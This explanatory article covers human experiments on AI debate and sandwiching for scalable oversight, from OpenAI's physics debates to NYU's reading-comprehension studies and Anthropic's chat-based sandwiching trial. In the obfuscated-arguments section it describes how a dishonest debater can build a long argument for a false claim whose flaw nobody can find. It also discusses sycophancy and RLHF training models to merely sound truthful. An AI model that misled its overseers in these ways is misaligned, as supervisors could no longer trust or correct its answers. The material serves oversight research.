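# Human Experiments on Debate and Sandwiching at NYU and Beyond

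## The problem of judging answers one cannot check

Debate and sandwiching are two experimental methods for studying how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two equally informed experts argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less informed judge chooses between them. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts try to get reliable answers out of an unreliable model, and researchers use expert answers only afterwards, to score the attempt. Samuel Bowman's research group at New York University (NYU) and its collaborators ran a series of such experiments from 2021 on, at first with people as both debaters and judges. Later studies put language models in one role or both. The question throughout is when debate makes a judge more accurate, and relative to which baseline.

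The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance. The paper uses medical advice as an example. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 has absorbed far more medical research than any clinician could read, along with outdated and debunked research and much uninformed social media writing. Someone without medical training who asks it about a persistent cough gets a fluent paragraph and cannot tell which of these sources it reflects. A doctor could check the paragraph, but doctors cannot check every answer, and if a model knew more than any doctor, even a doctor could not check its answers.

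The usual way of training AI assistants does not remove this difficulty and may make it worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, developers train a separate reward model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the language model until its outputs score highly. The only information about truth in this process comes from the raters. Suppose two answers about the cough differ only in that one recommends a drug that does not work. A rater who does not know this will score them alike, or will prefer the bad answer if it reads better or agrees with what the rater already believed. More ratings from people who share this ignorance do not help. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, conclude that under these conditions RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful. They see an early form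 of the problem in sycophancy, the tendency of models to echo the user's opinions. This can happen without any intent to deceive because, as Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a system that learns from human judgments may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best.

### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposes having another AI system search for flaws in an answer. The procedure is a game in which two agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then picks the winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. The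 agents learn by self-play, in which copies of a model compete against each other, much as programs have learned Go. After training, the developers need only the opening answer and don't have to run a debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, an agent that opens with a falsehood can expect its opponent to expose it, and will lose. Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They present the claim as something to test in each setting, not as a proven result.

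In their example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, she loses. The judge can decide without having thought of the passport problem or the expedited service.

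Such a debate leaves out nearly everything one might want to know about Alaska and Bali. It follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, and that line is evidence about the whole tree only because either agent would have taken a better line if there were one. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a novice cannot assess a champion's move but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players. A debate in which one side overlooks its best argument is weak evidence about the answer, so experiments on debate partly measure the debaters' skill.

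Irving and colleagues also offer an analogy from complexity theory. The judge is an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows only moderately with the length of the question *q*. If a single agent supplies evidence *x*, the judge can settle the questions in the class NP, those with a quickly checkable proof (∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*)). If two agents play optimally and alternate for a polynomial number of moves (∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*), the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy and that they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

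Human judges are not polynomial-time algorithms, and much of the later work concerns the difference. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who changes course when someone points out a bias may do better with debate than unaided, but a judge who welcomes whatever confirms the bias may do worse, because the winning strategy is then to appeal to that bias. They suspect that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and they did not know whether people are above it. Debate can also fail for reasons other than the judge's bias. When OpenAI researchers later ran debates between people, they encountered obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false answer containing an error that neither the judge nor the opponent can locate.

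### Sandwiching

Testing any of this is hard because when a judge cannot check an answer, the researcher often cannot either. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way around this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). She had noticed that models could already outperform some people, but not all, at some tasks. GPT-3 seemed to know enough to give better health advice than the strangers she might otherwise ask on Reddit or Facebook, although it did not reliably do so. She proposed "sandwiching" a model between people who are less capable than it at a task and people who are more capable, then looking for a procedure that lets the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. For example, people who cannot code might train a model to write short programs as well as it would if software engineers had trained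 it. In another example, people who are fluent in only one of two languages supervise a model that translates between them.

Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic later defined the roles. The expert evaluators have the skill and knowledge to oversee the task, and they serve only as a reference. The model has most of what the task requires, in that a moderate intervention such as fine-tuning on good examples would bring it out, but it performs much worse than the experts when simply asked to do the task. The non-expert participants understand the task and act in good faith, but lack something they would need to do or supervise it without help.

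The work proceeds in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model using the oversight technique under study, and they revise their attempt until they are convinced that the model performs satisfactorily. They may use no help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the technique and run the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any technique of that type is sufficient and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how much harm the failures would do. The aim is to find a technique with which non-experts get the inner loop right on the first attempt, because nobody could run the outer loop for a model that surpasses every expert. The first sandwiching experiment, by Bowman and colleagues, was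 simpler. Participants could only converse with a fixed model, and an existing answer key took the place of the experts.

Sandwiching is a test design, and debate is one of the techniques researchers can test with it. Bowman and colleagues consider the two a good fit because a debater on the wrong side has to make the best case for a false answer. Even a normally helpful model will therefore produce the kind of misleading argument that overseers need to learn to withstand.

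In the comments on Cotra's post, one reader expected the procedure to yield results that look good to the supervisors without being good, and compared it to a business owner commissioning a contract from a lawyer. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, yet after centuries of practice the pair usually do worse than an owner who is also an expert in contracts. Cotra agreed that this was a danger. She endorsed the rule that experts, and any data from them, must stay out of training, and thought that attempts at sandwiching could prompt the ideas that were still missing. Another commenter observed that people largely agree on what counts as good medical advice but not on many moral questions. This limits the design, because the non-experts can only be scored against answers that experts agree on.

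### A reading test that resists skimming

Irving and Askell wanted questions for debate experiments to have a true answer that the experimenters know and a plausible false answer. The debaters should know more than the judge, and a complete proof of the answer should be too long to fit into the debate. The judge must still be able to check at least some facts. For example, two people who saw a coin land cannot usefully debate the result before a judge who will never see the coin.

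Bowman's group had a dataset that met most of these conditions, although it was built to test machine reading. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 381 English texts averaging 5,159 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). Three quarters are stories, mostly science fiction, from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. The rest are articles from Slate magazine and other nonfiction. The team hired 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text in full, and each wrote ten four-option multiple-choice questions about it.

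Five annotators then attempted every question under a time limit. They read the question and the options first, and had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to choose. Other annotators, three per question in the training set and five in the development and test sets, read the whole text without a time limit. Besides answering, they reported whether the question had a single best answer and which wrong option was the best distractor. Pang and colleagues kept a question if the majority agreed on an answer and found the question clear, which left 6,737 of 7,620. They placed a question in the HARD subset if most of the timed annotators had answered it wrongly. This subset contains 3,360 questions, just under half of those kept, and the writers earned bonuses for contributing to it.

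People who have read the story can usually answer HARD questions. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of them to new readers with no time limit, the majority of three readers matched the answer key 89.1% of the time. Because the match is imperfect, a judge can be marked wrong because of the answer key as well as because a dishonest debater misled them. Debate experimenters usually narrow the subset further, to questions that every untimed reader answered correctly, and reduce the four options to the correct answer and the best distractor, so a pure guess is right half the time.

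These experiments tend to use fiction because the judge must not already know the answer. One of the easier questions asks what a character fears most: being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, or living forever. General knowledge doesn't favor any of these answers. On a question about economics or medicine, a judge would already have opinions, and it would be hard to separate those from what the judge learned in the debate. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability before any argument began, and it was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Fiction has less of an advantage when the judge is a language model, since Gutenberg texts are public and the model may well have been trained on the story.

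### What the judge lacks, and what the result is compared with

If judges reach 75% accuracy after reading debates, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what information or expertise they lacked and how accurate they would have been without a debate.

Experimenters have created the expertise gap, meaning what the judge lacks, in different ways. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, limited reading time by showing judges the whole passage for 90 seconds, together with the arguments for each answer. Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and short excerpts that the software certified as verbatim. They regard this information asymmetry as the stronger gap, and as closer to the position of someone who supervises a far more knowledgeable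 system. They suspect that a judge with 90 seconds may learn enough from skimming to pay the debaters little attention.

In both cases the judge reasons as well as the debaters do and could answer the question after half an hour with the story. A gap in skill, as in Cotra's examples or in the debates between specialists before a layperson that Irving and Askell proposed, is harder to overcome, because quoting a line of a proof does not help a judge who cannot follow proofs. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, hid the text from their judges, and acknowledge that future models may surpass their supervisors in ways other than having read more. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, treat the difference in capability between judge and debater as a separate variable. Results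 from hidden-text experiments may not carry over to judges who lack the debaters' skill, and there is no obvious way to settle this by argument.

The simplest baseline for comparison is the naive or direct-answer baseline, in which the judge sees the question and the options but gets no help from any expert. When the judge can't see the science fiction story, accuracy on this baseline should be close to chance, so almost any honest information will improve on it. In a design with a time limit, the unaided judge can still read the passage for 90 seconds, so the baseline is higher. A gain over "no help" therefore means different things in the two designs.

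A quotes-only baseline gives the judge the excerpts without the arguments. Parrish and colleagues ran a similar condition, in which judges saw the timed passage and the selected snippets but no argument for either side. A debate supplies both evidence and rhetoric, and this baseline helps separate their effects. If the judges in the example above would have reached 80% from the quotes alone, then a debate that brings them to 75% has made them less accurate, even if 75% is much better than guessing.

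Most debate studies compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may question the expert. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who trusts every consultant scores 50%. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a human has to decide whether to believe one unreliable source. To keep the comparison fair, they allowed the consultant twice as much text and quotation per round as each debater.

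The main objection to the baseline is that the consultant argues for the correct answer only half the time. A judge who always trusts an assistant that is right nine times out of ten would score 90%, so Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a likely weak baseline. Michael and colleagues chose the even split so that the judge starts from the same odds as in a debate, and they grant that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* points out, however, that consultancy does have the same structure as ordinary use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. A stricter comparison is double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer, as in a debate, but the cases are written independently and so contain no rebuttals.

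## Human-written arguments from OpenAI's trials to two negative studies at NYU

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran a forerunner of the NYU experiments at OpenAI. They had people play the AI systems in a debate and tried to write rules under which the honest player would win. They wrote in *Writeup* that rules that let laypeople get honest answers from human experts might also be useful for training models.

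### Physics debates at OpenAI

Team members and contractors debated problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team had also tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read. They settled on physics because the judge then has to follow unfamiliar concepts, so the debaters have an advantage in understanding as well as information.

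At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare the workers' accuracy with their accuracy before they had seen anything and after a single explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer. The second baseline is close to what later became consultancy. The workers tended to hurry, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates were still unreliable, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Barnes and colleagues then dropped the comparisons and set a fixed target for judges, to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. This let the team try out new rules faster, but it also meant the trials produced no estimate of how much debate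 helps a judge.

Free text favored the dishonest side. In a debate about icebergs, one debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly and varied in density. The opponent avoided answering by pretending not to understand and asking a question of their own. A judge who knows no physics can hardly tell this from a fair request for clarification. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that breakdown, which left the honest debater attacking someone else's argument instead of presenting their own.

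The team responded by making the debates recursive. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. The next round covers only one disputed objection. After several rounds the judge rules on the last and narrowest dispute, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate. In the team's example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debater supports this partly by claiming that there are five primes up to 10, and supports that partly by claiming that there are two primes between 5 and 10. The judge only has to see that 7 is the one prime between 5 and 10, without counting the primes up to 20.

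The dishonest debater can exploit the ambiguity of "between." If the interval includes 5, the last claim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but the larger argument has then counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the claim is false. A debater who can wait for the opponent's objection will choose whichever reading avoids it. This happened often in the physics debates. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but the water spills over only if the displacement of ice and air together increases. With 250 characters per argument, the honest debater could not reliably show the judge that the meaning had changed.

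To address this, the team introduced cross-examination. The rule assumes that one can save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement and question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot tailor its answer. If its answers are consistent, the opponent knows which claim to challenge, and if they vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. In the complexity analogy, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, in which proofs may be exponentially long.

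The team could not save a copy of a person, so it devised substitutes. In one, a debater who receives an unexpected answer may go back to the original statement and replay the debate from there, with the opponent now committed to that answer. In another, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the statement answers in the opponent's place. Barnes told Filan in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. This was unworkable because an adversary can always ask about something not on the list.

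By the end of 2020 the team had added further rules. A dishonest debater could stall by repeatedly returning to the same question, so debaters now gave up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is earns these points back by exposing it, but a debater with no mistake to expose only loses points. The team also changed how it scored probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, that debater looks better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. Under the new rule, debaters got their highest expected score by stating the probability they believed. Judges also had to pass a screening test by answering all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question wrongly.

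### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

None of these rules helps when the honest debater does not know where the mistake is. Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was confident that it does if one ignores friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and argue that one pipe has higher pressure and so squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not point to the faulty step. Under the rules, an argument counts as correct if the opponent cannot find a flaw in it.

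In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named this pattern "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update*. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but even the dishonest one does not know where the few errors are, and a random search would probably miss them.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody knows how to find. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows quickly that a number is composite without revealing its factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

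1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

Together these claims imply that the number has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims is false but not which, because the dishonest debater chose X so that a factor seems about as likely on either side. If the honest debater challenges the first claim, the dishonest debater splits the range below X in the same way, and the process repeats. An honest debater who could always tell which half to challenge could factor the number. If the honest debater has to guess, the debate will almost always end at a small range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater will win because their last claim is true.

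The honest debater can say that there must be an error somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the primality test works. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who claims it contains an error without locating it. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular case to fool anyone, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is far easier than factoring, so failing to find an error in the proof means more.

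However, they think the method generalizes. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. To defend "A", the debater picks another statement, B, that also has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A', then A". The debater defends "if A, then F" in the same way with a third statement, C. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each further round doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false, so after ten rounds a randomly chosen claim has about a 0.1% chance of being false. In ordinary language, the debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something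 an honest person would say.

Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they studied. They also wrote honest arguments for comparison, and these were long and fragile too. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out, and the debaters' largest disagreement about any claim at the end of a branch was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

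They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its errors, which requires the argument to be short or to stay correct unless it has many errors. They thought many important decisions have no justification of either kind. One reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument in advance and that the honest one then quote the unsupported step. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

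Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had made up a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that someone with practice could produce them at will. She could sometimes sense that an argument in mechanics was suspicious, because explanations in terms of energy tend to be simpler than explanations in terms of forces, but she would have had no such sense in quantum physics. A judge could not rely on an expert's suspicion in any case, because it comes from having solved many problems, and a debate has no good way to convey that experience.

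### Letting debates end undecided

In a forum discussion of his group's first experiment (*A Small Negative Result on Debate*), Bowman (2022) said he was resigned to debate not reaching a correct conclusion in some non-trivial cases. He wanted to know whether there are significant families of questions on which it usually succeeds, and whether it tends to "fail gracefully", meaning that every outcome is either correct or a draw.

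A draw is better than a confident wrong answer, but it doesn't reward the honest debater for being right. The dishonest debater can also force a draw whenever it likes by making an obfuscated argument. Barnes had told Filan that the team worried as much about forced draws as about dishonest wins, because a procedure that always ends in a draw is unusable.

Theorists have tried to change the rules so that the honest side can win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge, which loses the main advantage of recursive debate.

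Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion and no longer require anyone to locate the error. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. A round goes as follows:

1. The estimator has already given a probability *p* for the claim under discussion. The prover says whether *p* is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
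2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
3. The prover earns points in proportion to the gap between the new probability and *p*, but only if they predicted its direction correctly. A wrong prediction costs points.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the topic of the next round.

If the estimator first gives a claim a probability of 90%, and its probabilities for the subclaims then imply 60%, a prover that labeled the first estimate "too high" gains 0.3 points on average, before a multiplier that grows each round. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

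The estimator can respond to an obfuscated argument by spreading its doubt evenly across the subclaims. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. In the older protocol, the estimator would have lost for failing to identify the false subclaim, but here the prover gains almost nothing.

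The guarantee for an honest prover depends on two assumptions. The first, provability, is that the prover can correctly answer every subquestion its breakdown raises. The second, stability, is that small errors about the subclaims do not add up to a large error about the conclusion. A breakdown is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. Overturning the majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favorable studies, so *ρ* is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

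If both assumptions hold for nearly all questions, an honest prover can expect to earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) over a debate with *d* levels of recursion, against any estimator. Dishonest provers are limited because, for every prover, there is an estimator that holds its expected earnings to about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This limit does not depend on stability. If an honest prover's argument is correct but unstable, the prover loses anyway, and people reject a true answer instead of accepting a false one, which is close to Bowman's graceful failure.

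An argument in which all *q* steps must hold has *ρ* equal to *q*, because the small chances of error at each step can add up to near certainty that some step is wrong. For such arguments, the protocol rewards honesty no more strongly than a debate in which the opponent challenges subclaims at random. The long chains of reasoning that troubled Barnes and Christiano are of this kind, and the arguments the protocol can handle resemble the robust ones they had already exempted. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The revised version of July 2026 uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

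The proof shows a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. It constructs the estimator with a procedure nobody could run, since each step needs the true answers. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which exceeds a billion for ten subclaims, so the number of subclaims per round has to stay small. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes replied that the technical work had impressed her, but that she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She was more excited about experiments.

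### One round of arguments

Bowman's group at NYU started with the simpler question of whether people judge better when they see an argument for each answer. Parrish and colleagues published an experiment in April 2022 as a step towards sandwiching, in which the expertise gap came from reading time. Reading a QuALITY text takes about 20 minutes, and the group wanted to know whether people could answer hard questions about one without spending that long. Language models of the time handled long texts poorly, so the group had people write the arguments, which should have given the method a better chance.

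Parrish and colleagues chose 14 writers from 112 applicants on the freelancing platform Upwork. The writers read each passage in full, argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, and supported it with one to three snippets from the text. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, five times as large if the answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The published dataset contains 2,944 arguments on 112 passages, and half of the arguments are for the correct answer.

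One question asks what shows the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot. The correct answer is that he doesn't realize he would be a celebrity at a fashionable bar. The wrong answer is his quaint behavior at the banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer who defended it quoted real sentences about Pond's modest wants and his preference for something more tangible than a watch. Someone who has not read the story has little reason to doubt the writer's interpretation.

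The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. They could study the question and its two options for as long as they liked. They then had 90 seconds with the passage and any other material from their condition, followed by 30 seconds to settle on an answer. In one condition they saw only the passage. The second added the snippets, which judges could click to jump to their place in the text, and the third added the arguments as well. Three judges answered each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question twice.

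The judges' accuracy depended somewhat on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. It was either the option that had misled earlier readers under time pressure or the one that readers with unlimited time had called the best distractor. In about half of the questions, the same option met both criteria.

| Wrong option met which criterion | Passage | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
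|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Misled timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Best distractor for untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

On questions that met both criteria, snippets raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 1.6 points. The three conditions rank in the same order in every row. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the snippets helped and that the arguments had no clear effect.

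The snippets probably helped by showing hurried readers where to look. Judges who had them did better even though they finished sooner, after a median of 54 seconds instead of 69. Those who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not. Even the snippets for the wrong answer contained real information about the story, because a dishonest writer could choose misleading quotes but could not make them up.

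The two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out what was wrong with the other's case, and the judge saw two confident interpretations that seemed about equally good. Judges who said they used the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Some of the others seem to have reacted to features unrelated to the truth, such as length. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were 1.2 points more likely to choose its answer, although the arguments for correct answers were no longer than the rest. Lack of time does not seem to explain the result, since the researchers saw almost no difference between limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot.

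The researchers call the experiment a case study of limited scope and suspect that debate may need several turns, so that each side can attack the weaknesses of the other's argument. They also defend showing people arguments known to be misleading, because models already produce false explanations, and these may do more harm when nobody has warned the reader.

### The forum exchange and a second round

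Bowman described the result on the AI Alignment Forum as a very slight reason to think that debate is hard to use in practice. Barnes commented that the OpenAI team had tried debates about a short story and had come to expect that they would not work reliably. She thought this was because readers often don't know why they believe what they believe about a text. To judge whether a passage implies something it doesn't state, a reader combines expectations about what such a story is likely to mean with many small impressions of style and word choice, and cannot say afterwards which impressions mattered. An honest debater therefore can't give the judge the actual reason for the belief. Evidence can also be spread over many quotes that each count for little. The honest debater would have to persuade the judge that, say, ten weak quotes all favor one answer and that they add to one another instead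 of repeating the same point. Barnes guessed that the NYU study had failed simply because one turn does not go deep enough.

Christiano was more hopeful. He strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, although they might have to become quite complicated. If they could not, he would significantly revise his views about debate or about human reasoning. Bowman also expected debates with several turns to be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence their course.

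In October 2022 the group reported a first test of this idea in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022). They reused the arguments from April and hired new writers to rebut them. They also selected judges more carefully, hiring 32 of 144 applicants for a pilot and keeping the 16 who did best. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment instead of 90 seconds. They made one judgment after seeing the opening arguments and another after seeing the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition they saw the passage and all the snippets but no arguments.

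Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. Under the simple bonus scheme, abstaining paid best unless a judge was at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and some said they did not like to appear indecisive. The researchers then raised the threshold to 75% and told the judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong.

Under the simple scheme, judges without arguments were correct 74.8% of the time at both judgments. Judges with arguments were correct 72.8% of the time after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. They were also wrong more often, in 20.7% of second judgments compared with 17.5% without arguments, and more of their errors were confident. When the researchers encouraged abstention, error rates were nearly the same with and without arguments. At the second judgment, judges with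 arguments were correct 64.7% of the time and wrong 13.3%, compared with 66.7% and 13.7% without. Leaving out abstentions, the researchers found no significant effect of the arguments, the counter-arguments or the incentives on accuracy. With only 16 judges, they could have missed a modest effect in either direction, but they would probably have detected a large benefit.

The abstentions are also relevant to Bowman's hope for graceful failure. The stricter scheme reduced errors, but it also reduced correct answers, and more than one in eight judgments were still wrong. Judges who are allowed to abstain do not reliably do so when someone is misleading them.

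Poor writing does not explain the result. The researchers rated the arguments on four randomly chosen passages, and both the correct and incorrect sides averaged above 7 out of 10. Counter-arguments addressed the opposing case 90% of the time for the correct answer and 85% for the incorrect one. The ratings also showed a difference between types of question. When the text clearly supports one answer, the writer defending the wrong one has to take facts out of context or lie, and is at a strong disadvantage. When the question is about something like the mood of a story, both answers can be defensible, with one merely better. The researchers suspect that these questions make multiple-choice reading especially hard for debate. This fits Barnes's point about subtext, since an honest writer may have no decisive sentence to quote for their reading of a mood.

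Parrish and colleagues conclude that debate does not help with such reading questions and may do harm when judges have little reason to abstain, though it might still work for highly technical tasks. The October study did not settle Christiano's prediction, however, because its judges read two fixed rounds of text and could not question the writers, so a writer never had to answer the objection that mattered most to a particular judge. In an update to his forum post, Bowman wrote that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task and not with such tight limits on time and discussion. The group later obtained a positive result on QuALITY by hiding the story from the judges and letting them question the debaters over several rounds.

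## Sandwiching experiments with non-expert overseers

The first sandwiching experiment, which Bowman led at Anthropic in 2022, tested chat rather than debate. People answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable AI assistant, and nobody argued for an opposing answer. Bowman and colleagues chose chat because it was the obvious place to start, though they did not expect it to be the best technique. They mainly wanted to find out whether existing question sets suit the design, which requires that careful people do poorly when working alone and much better with the model's help.

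### Ten people and a chat window

The researchers used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) draws mostly on practice exams for high-school, undergraduate and professional students. On these questions, the researchers expected the model to know more of the relevant facts than the participants but to be poor at combining them. The other set, QuALITY, has questions about stories, and participants had five minutes per question, which is too short to read the story.

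The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants saw a chat pane next to the question, its options and a five-level confidence scale. The software did not pass the question on to the model, so participants had to decide what to ask, though for QuALITY it placed the whole story at the start of the conversation. A reset button erased the conversation from the model's memory but left it on the screen. According to the instructions, the assistant was very reluctant to contradict itself, so an early mistake would often shape its later answers unless the participant reset it.

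The data-labeling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 alone. On each task, one person did far better alone than the other four, scoring 84% on MMLU, where the others averaged 57%, and 89% on QuALITY, where they averaged 49%. Both of these people also beat the model. Bowman and colleagues left them out of the results because the experiment needs participants who lack something the model can supply.

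They also tested the model alone in three ways. They asked it each question directly, gave it five solved examples first, or had it write out its reasoning 20 times and answer from the attempt a reward model scored highest. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
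|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model, five examples | 61.9% | 4 | – | – |
| Model, best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| People with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

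With the assistant, people were about 18 points more accurate on MMLU and 28 points more accurate on QuALITY than without it. They also beat the model's best result by about 10 points on both tasks, and every participant scored above 71%.

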